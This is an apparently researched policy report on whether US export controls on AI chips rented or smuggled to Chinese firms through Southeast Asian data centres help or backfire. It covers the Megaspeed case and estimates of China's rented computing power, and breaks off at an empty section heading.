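# Whether tighter US chip controls on Southeast Asian data centres help or backfire

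## Why Chinese companies use American chips in Southeast Asia

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Chinese technology companies still want those chips, and many use them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. They mostly rent them. A company in Beijing or Hangzhou, for example, pays to use chips over a network while they stay in Malaysia. For years US export rules did not cover such rentals. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began to require licences for larger rentals and for most shipments of advanced chips to these four countries. People disagree about whether this will slow Chinese AI development or mainly push the region towards Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

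### What the chips do and how to count them

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs through a long series of mathematical operations. Its behaviour depends on numerical settings called weights, which are useless before training. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes training as feeding the model large quantities of data while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Inference means running the finished model for its users.

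Training and inference both need advanced chips, AI processors such as Nvidia's H100 and its successors that are powerful enough to require a US export licence. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips running one job for weeks and constantly exchanging results, so they must be close together in a cluster. Inference is easier to spread out, because one copy of a model fits on one or a few servers and a popular service runs many copies.

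A developer in China can send code and data to a cluster in Malaysia and download the trained weights without moving any hardware across a border.

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length adjusts for the fact that chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. The server version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high, which assume a shortcut called sparsity that the legal measure excludes. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main licensing threshold of 4,800. A second test covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600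 if their performance is high enough relative to their silicon area.

To add up different chips, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. When the conversion is based on TPP, they divide each chip's TPP by 15,824, the TPP of an H100. An H100 therefore counts as 1, a chip exactly at the 4,800 threshold as 0.3, and Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, as 2.3. A hall with 1,000 H100s and 1,000 B200s holds roughly 3,300 H100-equivalents.

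The unit is crude because it ignores memory speed. Nvidia's H200 also counts as 1 because it performs as many operations per second as the H100, but it moves data in and out of memory over 40% faster, which matters a good deal for inference.

### Owners, operators and tenants

Several companies can be involved in renting a single chip. A property developer may own the building and hold the electricity contract. The operator runs the data centre or the chips in it but may own neither, since a leasing company or another investor can own the servers. The tenant is the customer that rents the chips.

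Some data-centre tenants rent space and power and bring their own servers, so somebody has to ship chips to them. Others rent computing power on servers that the operator has already installed, and receive no chips. The difference matters a great deal in export law, and most of the argument is about the second arrangement, called remote access.

US rules also treat a company as Chinese-headquartered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts, even if the contract lists its Singapore address.

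### The rules before November 2026

The legal basis of the rental business is older than the chip controls. In 2008 a company asked BIS whether the export rules covered selling computing capacity over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that they did not, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer, and that the provider need not ask about the customer's nationality. But a provider that also sent the customer controlled software or non-public technical manuals would be exporting those. An American provider also needed a licence if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

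Five years later, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use on a remote server without downloading it. Neither opinion mentions AI.

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences to export advanced chips, and the equipment to make them, to China, on the ground that they could help with weapons design, military modernisation and mass surveillance. In October 2023 it extended the controls to more countries. It also began to require a licence to send the chips anywhere in the world to a firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. A Chinese company could then no longer lawfully avoid the ban by ordering through its Malaysian subsidiary.

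Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent access to them. Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) pointed out that the new rule did not restrict providers of "infrastructure as a service", the industry's term for rented computing power. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only asked for comments on possible restrictions, so it knew about the gap three years before it acted.

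The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was the first attempt at broader controls. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with different terms for three groups of countries. Companies from 18 allies and partners could go on buying largely as before. Nothing changed for China and the other embargoed countries. Every other country, including Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, got a national allocation of chips for 2025 to 2027. Small orders were exempt, and data centres that passed a security review could get larger quantities. Companies in the allied countries that wanted chips without a licence also had to certify that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models.

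Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Two days before that, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told BIS not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists reasons including the burden on industry and diplomatic friction with partners that the rule had put in a "second tier".

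BIS left a warning in place of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes a policy statement under which some AI training for Chinese parties could need a licence if the supplier knew about it. The statement relied on older catch-all controls on uses such as weapons and military intelligence, so it posed less risk to an operator training an ordinary commercial chatbot for a Chinese tenant.

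Then Washington loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The rule set heavy conditions: shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to American customers, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the applicant had to list any remote users from China and seven other places.

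Under the rule, BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered firms outside China. As a side effect, a Chinese company might now get a licence to install H200s in Shanghai, while its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur would probably be refused one for the same chips.

By then some buyers doubted whether the rule on subsidiaries was still in force, because the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide provision that BIS had said it would not enforce. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement dated from November 2023 and still applied. Data centres acting in good faith could keep running the chips they had until further notice.

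China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls. Trade lawyers cited in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) saw the guidance as a clarification of existing law, but Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* took the view that subsidiaries in places like Malaysia had been buying legally until then. The text of the rules favours the lawyers' reading. The 2023 requirement was explicit, BIS never announced that it was dropping it, and the H200 rule of January 2026 kept the presumption of denial for such firms. Buyers could point only to the fact that the requirement was now in a provision that BIS had said it would not enforce.

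Put together, the rules of early autumn 2026 treated the same chip very differently depending on who took delivery of it.

| Transaction | Position in early autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese firm buys H200s for use in China | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case |
| Chinese firm buys newer chips, such as the B200, for use in China | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm buys any advanced chip | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
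| Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent buys advanced chips | No licence in practice |
| Chinese firm rents computing power from that operator | No licence, apart from uses such as weapons and military intelligence |

Lawyers still disagree about the bottom row. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states that before November 2026, US controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is more cautious, and warns that the government now makes "contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users. The word "for" may leave room for dispute. The 2023 requirement covers chips for Chinese-headquartered firms, which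 could arguably include chips that an operator installs to the order of a single Chinese tenant. For ordinary rental, though, the 2009 opinion was on the public record and BIS had never withdrawn it.

### Why Malaysia and its neighbours

Chinese companies use American chips in Southeast Asia partly because the 2023 rule left out several countries there. When BIS lengthened its list of restricted destinations, it added Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but not Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia. An operator in any of those four countries could order thousands of Nvidia chips without a US export licence, which made them some of the few places near China where a large cluster could be built quickly and legally.

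The other reasons are more ordinary. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) says that land, electricity and fast-growing digital markets drew billions of dollars in pledges from American and Chinese technology companies. Singapore, the region's established hub, is short of land and electricity. It held back new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and much of the building moved across the strait to the Malaysian state of Johor.

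Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, finds that Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's data centre rental market because they have to train models in competition with American companies and cannot easily get the latest chips at home. She contrasts this with the United States, where data centres that companies build for their own use made up 48% of live capacity in June 2026. Operators in Johor have to find tenants, and Chinese firms had the strongest reason to rent there.

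Even after the H200 rule, a Chinese developer that wanted Nvidia's newest generation of chips still had to look abroad, because the B200 and related chips are far above the 21,000 limit.

### Two views of what to do about it

One view is that Southeast Asian data centres let Chinese companies get around US chip controls. The controls exist to limit what Chinese developers can do with American computing power, and a model trained in Johor is as capable as one trained in Shanghai. If that is right, a rule that bans selling chips to Chinese firms but lets them rent the same chips abroad achieves little beyond some added expense and inconvenience. The US government holds this view. The press release from BIS (2026) presents the November rule as a way to keep companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule itself, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access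 to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones and lists weapons development and cyber-espionage among the dangers.

Opponents of tighter controls argue that cutting off Chinese companies' access to American chips in Southeast Asia would backfire. Governments in the region want data centres regardless of who supplies the chips. If getting American chips involves delays, paperwork and the risk of refusal, they may turn to Huawei and Chinese cloud companies, and whatever the region builds on Chinese technology will be hard to move to American technology later. Renting chips to Chinese companies also has an advantage for Washington over selling to them, because the chips stay outside China and the data centre operator can cut off access.

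Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, opposed limits on chip exports throughout his tenure (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in this position, but some in government have made a similar case. When BIS (2026) made H200 sales possible in January, Kessler argued that selling to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That argument seems to apply to Johor as much as to Shanghai. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes Southeast Asian governments that have to choose whose technology to build on while also stopping illegal resale of restricted chips.

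Tighter controls would help only if Chinese developers depend heavily on rented chips and have no good substitute. For the controls to backfire, Chinese suppliers must have enough competitive chips to spare for export, and governments in the region must be willing to take them. The controls could also do both, if they hold back Chinese training for a year or two and later lead American companies to lose the region's business.

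## How the chips reach Chinese users: rental and smuggling

A Chinese company that cannot get a licence for advanced chips can still rent chips that stay in Johor or Bangkok, or buy chips that somebody has smuggled into China. Before November 2026, renting was mostly legal, while smuggling was a crime under US law. People debating the controls often fail to distinguish the two, partly because one company, Megaspeed, is linked to both. It rented out computing power on a huge scale, and American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some of its chips went on to China.

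### A rental deal, step by step

Megaspeed started in Singapore in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). It is a "neocloud", a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Reuters reviewed 110 of its internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, and the list in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) is the most detailed public account of how such a business works. The $13.3 billion total is a poor guide to Megaspeed's size because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Reuters also could not establish which deals went through or who finally used the computing power.

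Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is a customer that appears repeatedly in the records. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Both entries amended an agreement that runs until March 2028. As a Chinese-headquartered firm, Apex could not lawfully have bought these chips without a US licence, but it could rent them.

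The operator then buys the hardware. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, placed some of its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker. Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, which the US government blacklisted in 2023.

| Speedmatrix's largest recorded orders from Aivres | Price | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 (Blackwell) racks | $804 million, plus $136 million for components | 17,900 |
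| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,900 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 18,000 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,700 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | 6,500 |

The orders come to about 70,000 chips for $2.5 billion, assuming the usual eight chips per server and 72 per rack.

None of these orders needed a US licence as long as Megaspeed had no Chinese parent company. Chinese shareholders alone would not have triggered the 2023 requirement. Whether Megaspeed had a Chinese parent is uncertain, because C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Malaysia requires no import licence, so Aivres and Nvidia were the companies best placed to notice anything odd at this stage.

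Some purchases seem to match particular rentals. One agreement with Apex, worth $1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 racks in the table, which matches the output of 72 GB300 chips working with 16-bit numbers. So Apex apparently reserved the whole order, about 45,000 H100-equivalents. Another Apex agreement covers 2,248 computing modules, the same as the number of H200 servers in the table's third row.

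Alibaba's subsidiary Apex may also have paid for much of the hardware up front. Its two deposits in March 2025 each came to about $3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix agreed to pay $3.2 million for each GB300 rack, or $3.8 million with the extra components, so if the systems were comparable, Apex advanced roughly their cost. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found corporate records showing that Speedmatrix had pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba had financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex.

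Deals like this may fall under the 2023 requirement, depending on how the disputed word "for" is read. A cloud company that buys a set number of racks with a single Chinese customer's money, and pledges equipment to that customer, comes close to buying on the customer's behalf. US authorities have not said publicly that Megaspeed's deals with Apex broke the requirement.

The operator also needs data-centre space. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an agreement with YTL DC South, part of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, for 96 megawatts of capacity over seven years. The price was $897 million, and Megaspeed had to provide a $300 million bank guarantee. It recorded smaller leases with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science. Megaspeed rents from the landlord and Apex rents from Megaspeed, so the landlord may have no contract with the Chinese user. The landlord can see the racks, the electricity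 bill and the name of whoever pays the rent. Malaysian regulations do not oblige data centres to disclose their end users (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

Finally, the customer's engineers log in and run their work, usually from China, though some have travelled. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home. The operator knows who the customer is and how many chips it uses, but not necessarily what the model is for. US rules allowed this arrangement, except for uses such as weapons work.

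Nvidia could also see some of this. According to Teoh, it requires its cloud partners to share certain information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to no more than 49% of the services they offer. A cap that high makes sense only if Nvidia regarded Chinese tenants as ordinary customers, which they legally were at the time.

### Smuggling, from first purchase to Chinese buyer

Smuggling can begin with the same purchase. A company outside China orders servers and names itself or a local data centre as the end user. Before November 2026, it needed no US licence if it intended to keep them in Malaysia. If the buyer or seller knows that the servers are going on to China, the sale already breaks US law.

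In the largest case so far, prosecutors allege that people inside the seller ran the scheme, though the seller ought to be the first to notice one. In March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two colleagues. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, they allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asian intermediaries, using forged documents and dummy equipment to get past auditors. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the indictment in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Prosecutors describe a front company that had nowhere to store or use most of what it ordered, and they explicitly state that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. The charges were still unproven when Epoch AI wrote about them in April 2026.

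The servers pass from the front company through one or more transit countries. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so sending a restricted chip onwards is not in itself an offence there, though lying about it can be. Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026, with offences that include fraud by false representation. The first three arrests concerned servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (July 2026) reports that police had seized or blocked assets worth more than 56 million Singapore dollars.

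Malaysia had a wider gap in its export rules. Until July 2025 it required no permit to send American AI chips out of the country, although sending them to China without a US licence violated American law. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every Nvidia shipment so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship".

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Part of it may have other causes, since customs offices often classify goods differently and some count by country of manufacture. C4ADS looked for individual shipments and found 50, worth only $13.4 million in total, that carried restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India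 and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

Once the chips are in China, they are sold mostly in the open, because Chinese law does not forbid selling them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in online marketplaces in 2024. One broker arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI counts those chips as smuggled despite the inspection. Public bodies also buy restricted chips. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 between July 2025 and January 2026, as small parts of much larger contracts.

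### The Megaspeed investigations

Much of the public suspicion of Megaspeed comes from a gap between the number of chips it imported and the number Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, at a cost of at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The remaining 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage or somewhere Nvidia's catalogue did not cover. Epoch AI calculates that anywhere from none to all of them could have reached China.

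The US Department of Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement of 16 November (Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The statement refers to criminal conduct "that may have occurred" and announces no charges.

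According to Megaspeed's records, Speedmatrix ordered 249 racks of GB300 chips in July 2025, the month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. An order could still go through because a server maker such as Aivres stands between Nvidia and the final buyer. Reuters could not confirm that Aivres delivered the racks, and it found nothing in the records to show that hardware reached China. In AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), an Nvidia spokesperson says that the company is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

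Singapore's separate investigation concerns Singaporean offences. The fullest account is in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). In February 2025, police and customs officers began investigating whether several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations. The companies had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers then went somewhere else. Police learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the joint inspection in June, although the US Commerce Department had opened its own case the year before. They also wanted information from Supermicro, a supplier relevant to the wider inquiry, and the ministry complains that neither the company nor the US authorities gave much help.

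In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed any offence over the declarations. But they gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has confirmed that the investigation of the company and six other people continues, as AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports.

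Free Malaysia Today carried a Bloomberg report on 28 November that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. That would be evidence of restricted chips in China, but her link to the data centre does not establish that the chips came through Megaspeed, her former company.

By then Washington had acted without waiting for a verdict. On 24 November, still the 23rd in Washington, BIS put Megaspeed and six related entities on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist. They are:

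- Megaspeed International, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata in Singapore
- Speedmatrix and MSFusion in Malaysia
- Megaspeed (Thailand)
- PT Megaspeed International, which BIS listed under Malaysia but which is an Indonesian company, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*

Anyone who wants to supply the listed companies with goods or technology covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which BIS will refuse by default. BIS's stated reason is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. BIS can list a company on the basis of risk, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and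 says it never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. Alibaba called the allegation "groundless", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*. YTL Power, which runs YTL's data centres, denied helping China obtain the chips and said it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

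If the newspaper's account of Johor is correct, the chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba rented them for remote use. That was generally legal at the time, though buying the chips on Alibaba's behalf might not have been. Proof that Speedmatrix served Alibaba would therefore not prove smuggling. If anything, it would help explain where some of Megaspeed's chips were.

It is also unclear whether any of the chips later left Malaysia. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 13 November that there was no indication of Megaspeed moving Nvidia chips out of the country. On the same day, his trade ministry said that it was checking with customs and had not cleared anyone. DayOne, a data-centre landlord, cut its ties with Speedmatrix after the blacklisting, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

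### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch blended two estimates to reach it. The first started with known allegations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false reports and undetected cases, assuming that between 10% and 80% of diversion comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, which gave 700,000. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

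The known cases are limited evidence for an estimate as large as 660,000. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, and Megaspeed's 111,000 are the chips missing from Nvidia's count. If those chips turned out not to have been diverted, the documented total would fall by about two-fifths. Epoch AI allows for this possibility in its range. Its estimate also excludes all chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it doesn't measure how many they use in Johor.

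### Why the difference matters

Export officials can police smuggling by checking customs forms, serial numbers and whether racks are in the rooms where they should be. These checks do not stop an engineer in Hangzhou from logging in to a cluster in Malaysia. Stopping rental requires control over whom the operator serves, but such a rule would not affect a dealer in Shenzhen whose smuggled servers have already arrived.

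The November 2026 rule is meant to address both rental and smuggling. It requires a licence for shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion in all five higher than normal. The requirement affects rental as well as smuggling because genuine cloud companies order the same servers from the same suppliers as smugglers' fronts, so efforts to catch smugglers also burden those companies.

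Closing one route can also send users to the other. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Financial Times then reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips had entered China illegally between April and July. Epoch AI thinks tighter controls explain part of the growth in smuggling from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Companies that lose their rented clusters could also turn to smuggled chips. That would be worse for Washington, because no operator can cut off the user of a smuggled chip.

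Not every renter could switch to smuggled hardware. It can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and many of the known deals involve a few hundred or a few thousand chips, while Apex's contracts covered hundreds of racks. A large company such as Alibaba also has more to lose from getting caught than a small dealer does. But if the Supermicro indictment is right, smugglers moved half a billion dollars' worth of servers into China in two months, so large orders are possible.

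A rental business can also hide smuggling. An ordinary trading company that orders 50,000 chips attracts questions, but a cloud company with real tenants and leases has a reason to order that many and could smuggle some of them out unnoticed. Paperwork alone will not expose this, so inspectors have to visit the data centres and count the chips.

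## How much Chinese computing and training runs in the region

Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia. Cloud companies keep their customer lists confidential, and Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. The US government may not have had a count either. BIS's enforcement arm began only in August 2026 to list the countries where Chinese firms use Nvidia chips remotely, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

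Researchers estimate that Chinese companies rent roughly a quarter to two-fifths of their AI computing power abroad, most of it in Southeast Asia. These central estimates draw on company filings, press reports and records of individual data centres. It is much harder to tell how much of the computing power rented abroad is used for training.

### Buildings, chips and training runs

A lot of confusion comes from figures that measure different things. Data-centre companies report capacity in megawatts, the electrical power available to the equipment, and "contracted" capacity can include unfinished halls. In Johor, contracted capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to research cited in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing. SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual data centres, counted about 3,000 megawatts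 under construction across Malaysia in 2025 and argued that only AI could explain so much capacity in one place.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a ratio of about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the mix of Nvidia chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If every contracted megawatt in Johor powered a similar mix, the state would hold roughly 2.2 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.74 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in total at that time. Johor surely holds far fewer, because some of the halls are unfinished and others contain ordinary servers. Some of the halls also belong to American companies.

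Installed chips also sit idle much of the time. In the demand-side part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino assumes that chips serving users are busy about 55% of the time, since demand drops overnight and operators keep some spare capacity for peaks. He assumes training clusters run for about four months a year and then sit idle or switch to inference.

A 100-megawatt hall full of Nvidia chips would hold about 94,500 H100-equivalents. If all of them did inference, about 52,000 would be busy at any moment and none would be training. Accurate news reports could give any of these figures for the same building.

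### China's total

The most detailed count of Chinese computing power is Aqib Zakaria's, in the supply-side part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026). He added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented, mostly up to the end of 2025.

| Source of the chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
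| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Remote access abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Zakaria trusts the figure for legal purchases most, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. He trusts the remote figure least and calls it "the mother of all uncertainties".

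The 90% range for the total looks too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures, so the true total would be 4.8 million only if all four estimates were far too low. If the errors are independent, the real 90% range is narrower. But they may not be fully independent, because all four estimates rely on the same conversion into H100-equivalents.

Corvino estimated the number of chips from the work they have to do. He calculated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other inference need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running non-stop. Dividing by 55% gives 431,000 installed. Adding 128,000 for training brings the total to about 558,000, the minimum that could do all the work he identified. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has ever acquired are operating at a given moment, which implies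 that it has acquired 2.8 million. Zakaria reached the same total, and the two made their estimates without consulting each other.

The match is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the 20% figure. Corvino's answer would be 5.6 million with 10% and 1.9 million with 30%. The last step also seems to count idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle overnight or between training runs. On Corvino's own figures, about 270,000 chips are operating at a given moment, and dividing that by 20% gives roughly 1.4 million.

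Chinese government figures are a better check on the chips inside China. Caijing reports an official total of 2,185 exaflops of "intelligent computing" at the end of June 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). The official breakdown by Chinese region adds up to 100%, so the total evidently leaves out clusters abroad. If officials count 16-bit operations, as is usual, the total equals about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. A reader posted a government speech under Zakaria's article that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the same conversion. Zakaria's total without the rented chips is 1.8 million. Epoch AI's finding that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power implies a total of about 2 million.

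These sources overlap a little, since Zakaria took many of his chip counts from Epoch AI, but the government's figure is independent of both. A home total of about 1.6 to 2 million at the end of 2025 therefore seems reasonable. If officials count 8-bit operations instead, their figures halve and no longer match the other estimates.

### The share rented abroad

To estimate the number of rented chips, Zakaria listed the overseas clusters that reporters and tender documents had linked to Chinese companies and gave each a plausible range of sizes. He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew a random size for each cluster and added them up. He also included a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. The central result, 1.03 million H100-equivalents, is 36% of his total. If the other three categories stay at their central values, the share is 25% at the low end of his range for rented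 chips and 50% at the high end.

The multiplier matters because nobody can check it. Zakaria asked four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese-headquartered firms, and none would tell him. He heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking smaller cloud companies for chips, but could not tell how many of those companies agreed.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), published in May, gives upper and lower bounds instead of a central estimate. For the upper bound, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. She subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which leaves 16 million, then subtracts what the leading American AI developers use and some other sales, which leaves about 9 million. This is the amount that was available for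 anyone to rent, so it is a weak guide to how much Chinese companies rented. The lower bound, about 670,000, is the total from deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

The third estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to Garcia Herrero, the institute estimates that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% by 2027. If the stock of chips at home doubled over that period, the rented amount would have to more than triple to reach that share.

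The 23% is much lower than ChinaTalk's 36%. King's figures are higher still. She writes that renting could be adding over 60% to China's computing power, which would make rented chips at least 37% of the total. Most of the disagreement with King seems to be about how many chips China has at home. If China has 2.2 million H100-equivalents at home, as the official figure for mid-2026 suggests, a rented share of 23% means 660,000 rented chips, almost exactly King's lower bound. King gets a higher share from a similar number of rented chips because she assumes a home stock of about 1.1 million at most. ChinaTalk's share is higher than 23% mainly because it allows for undiscovered clusters.

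A fair central guess is therefore roughly 700,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026. That is about half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, but shared among all of China's AI companies.

### The region's share

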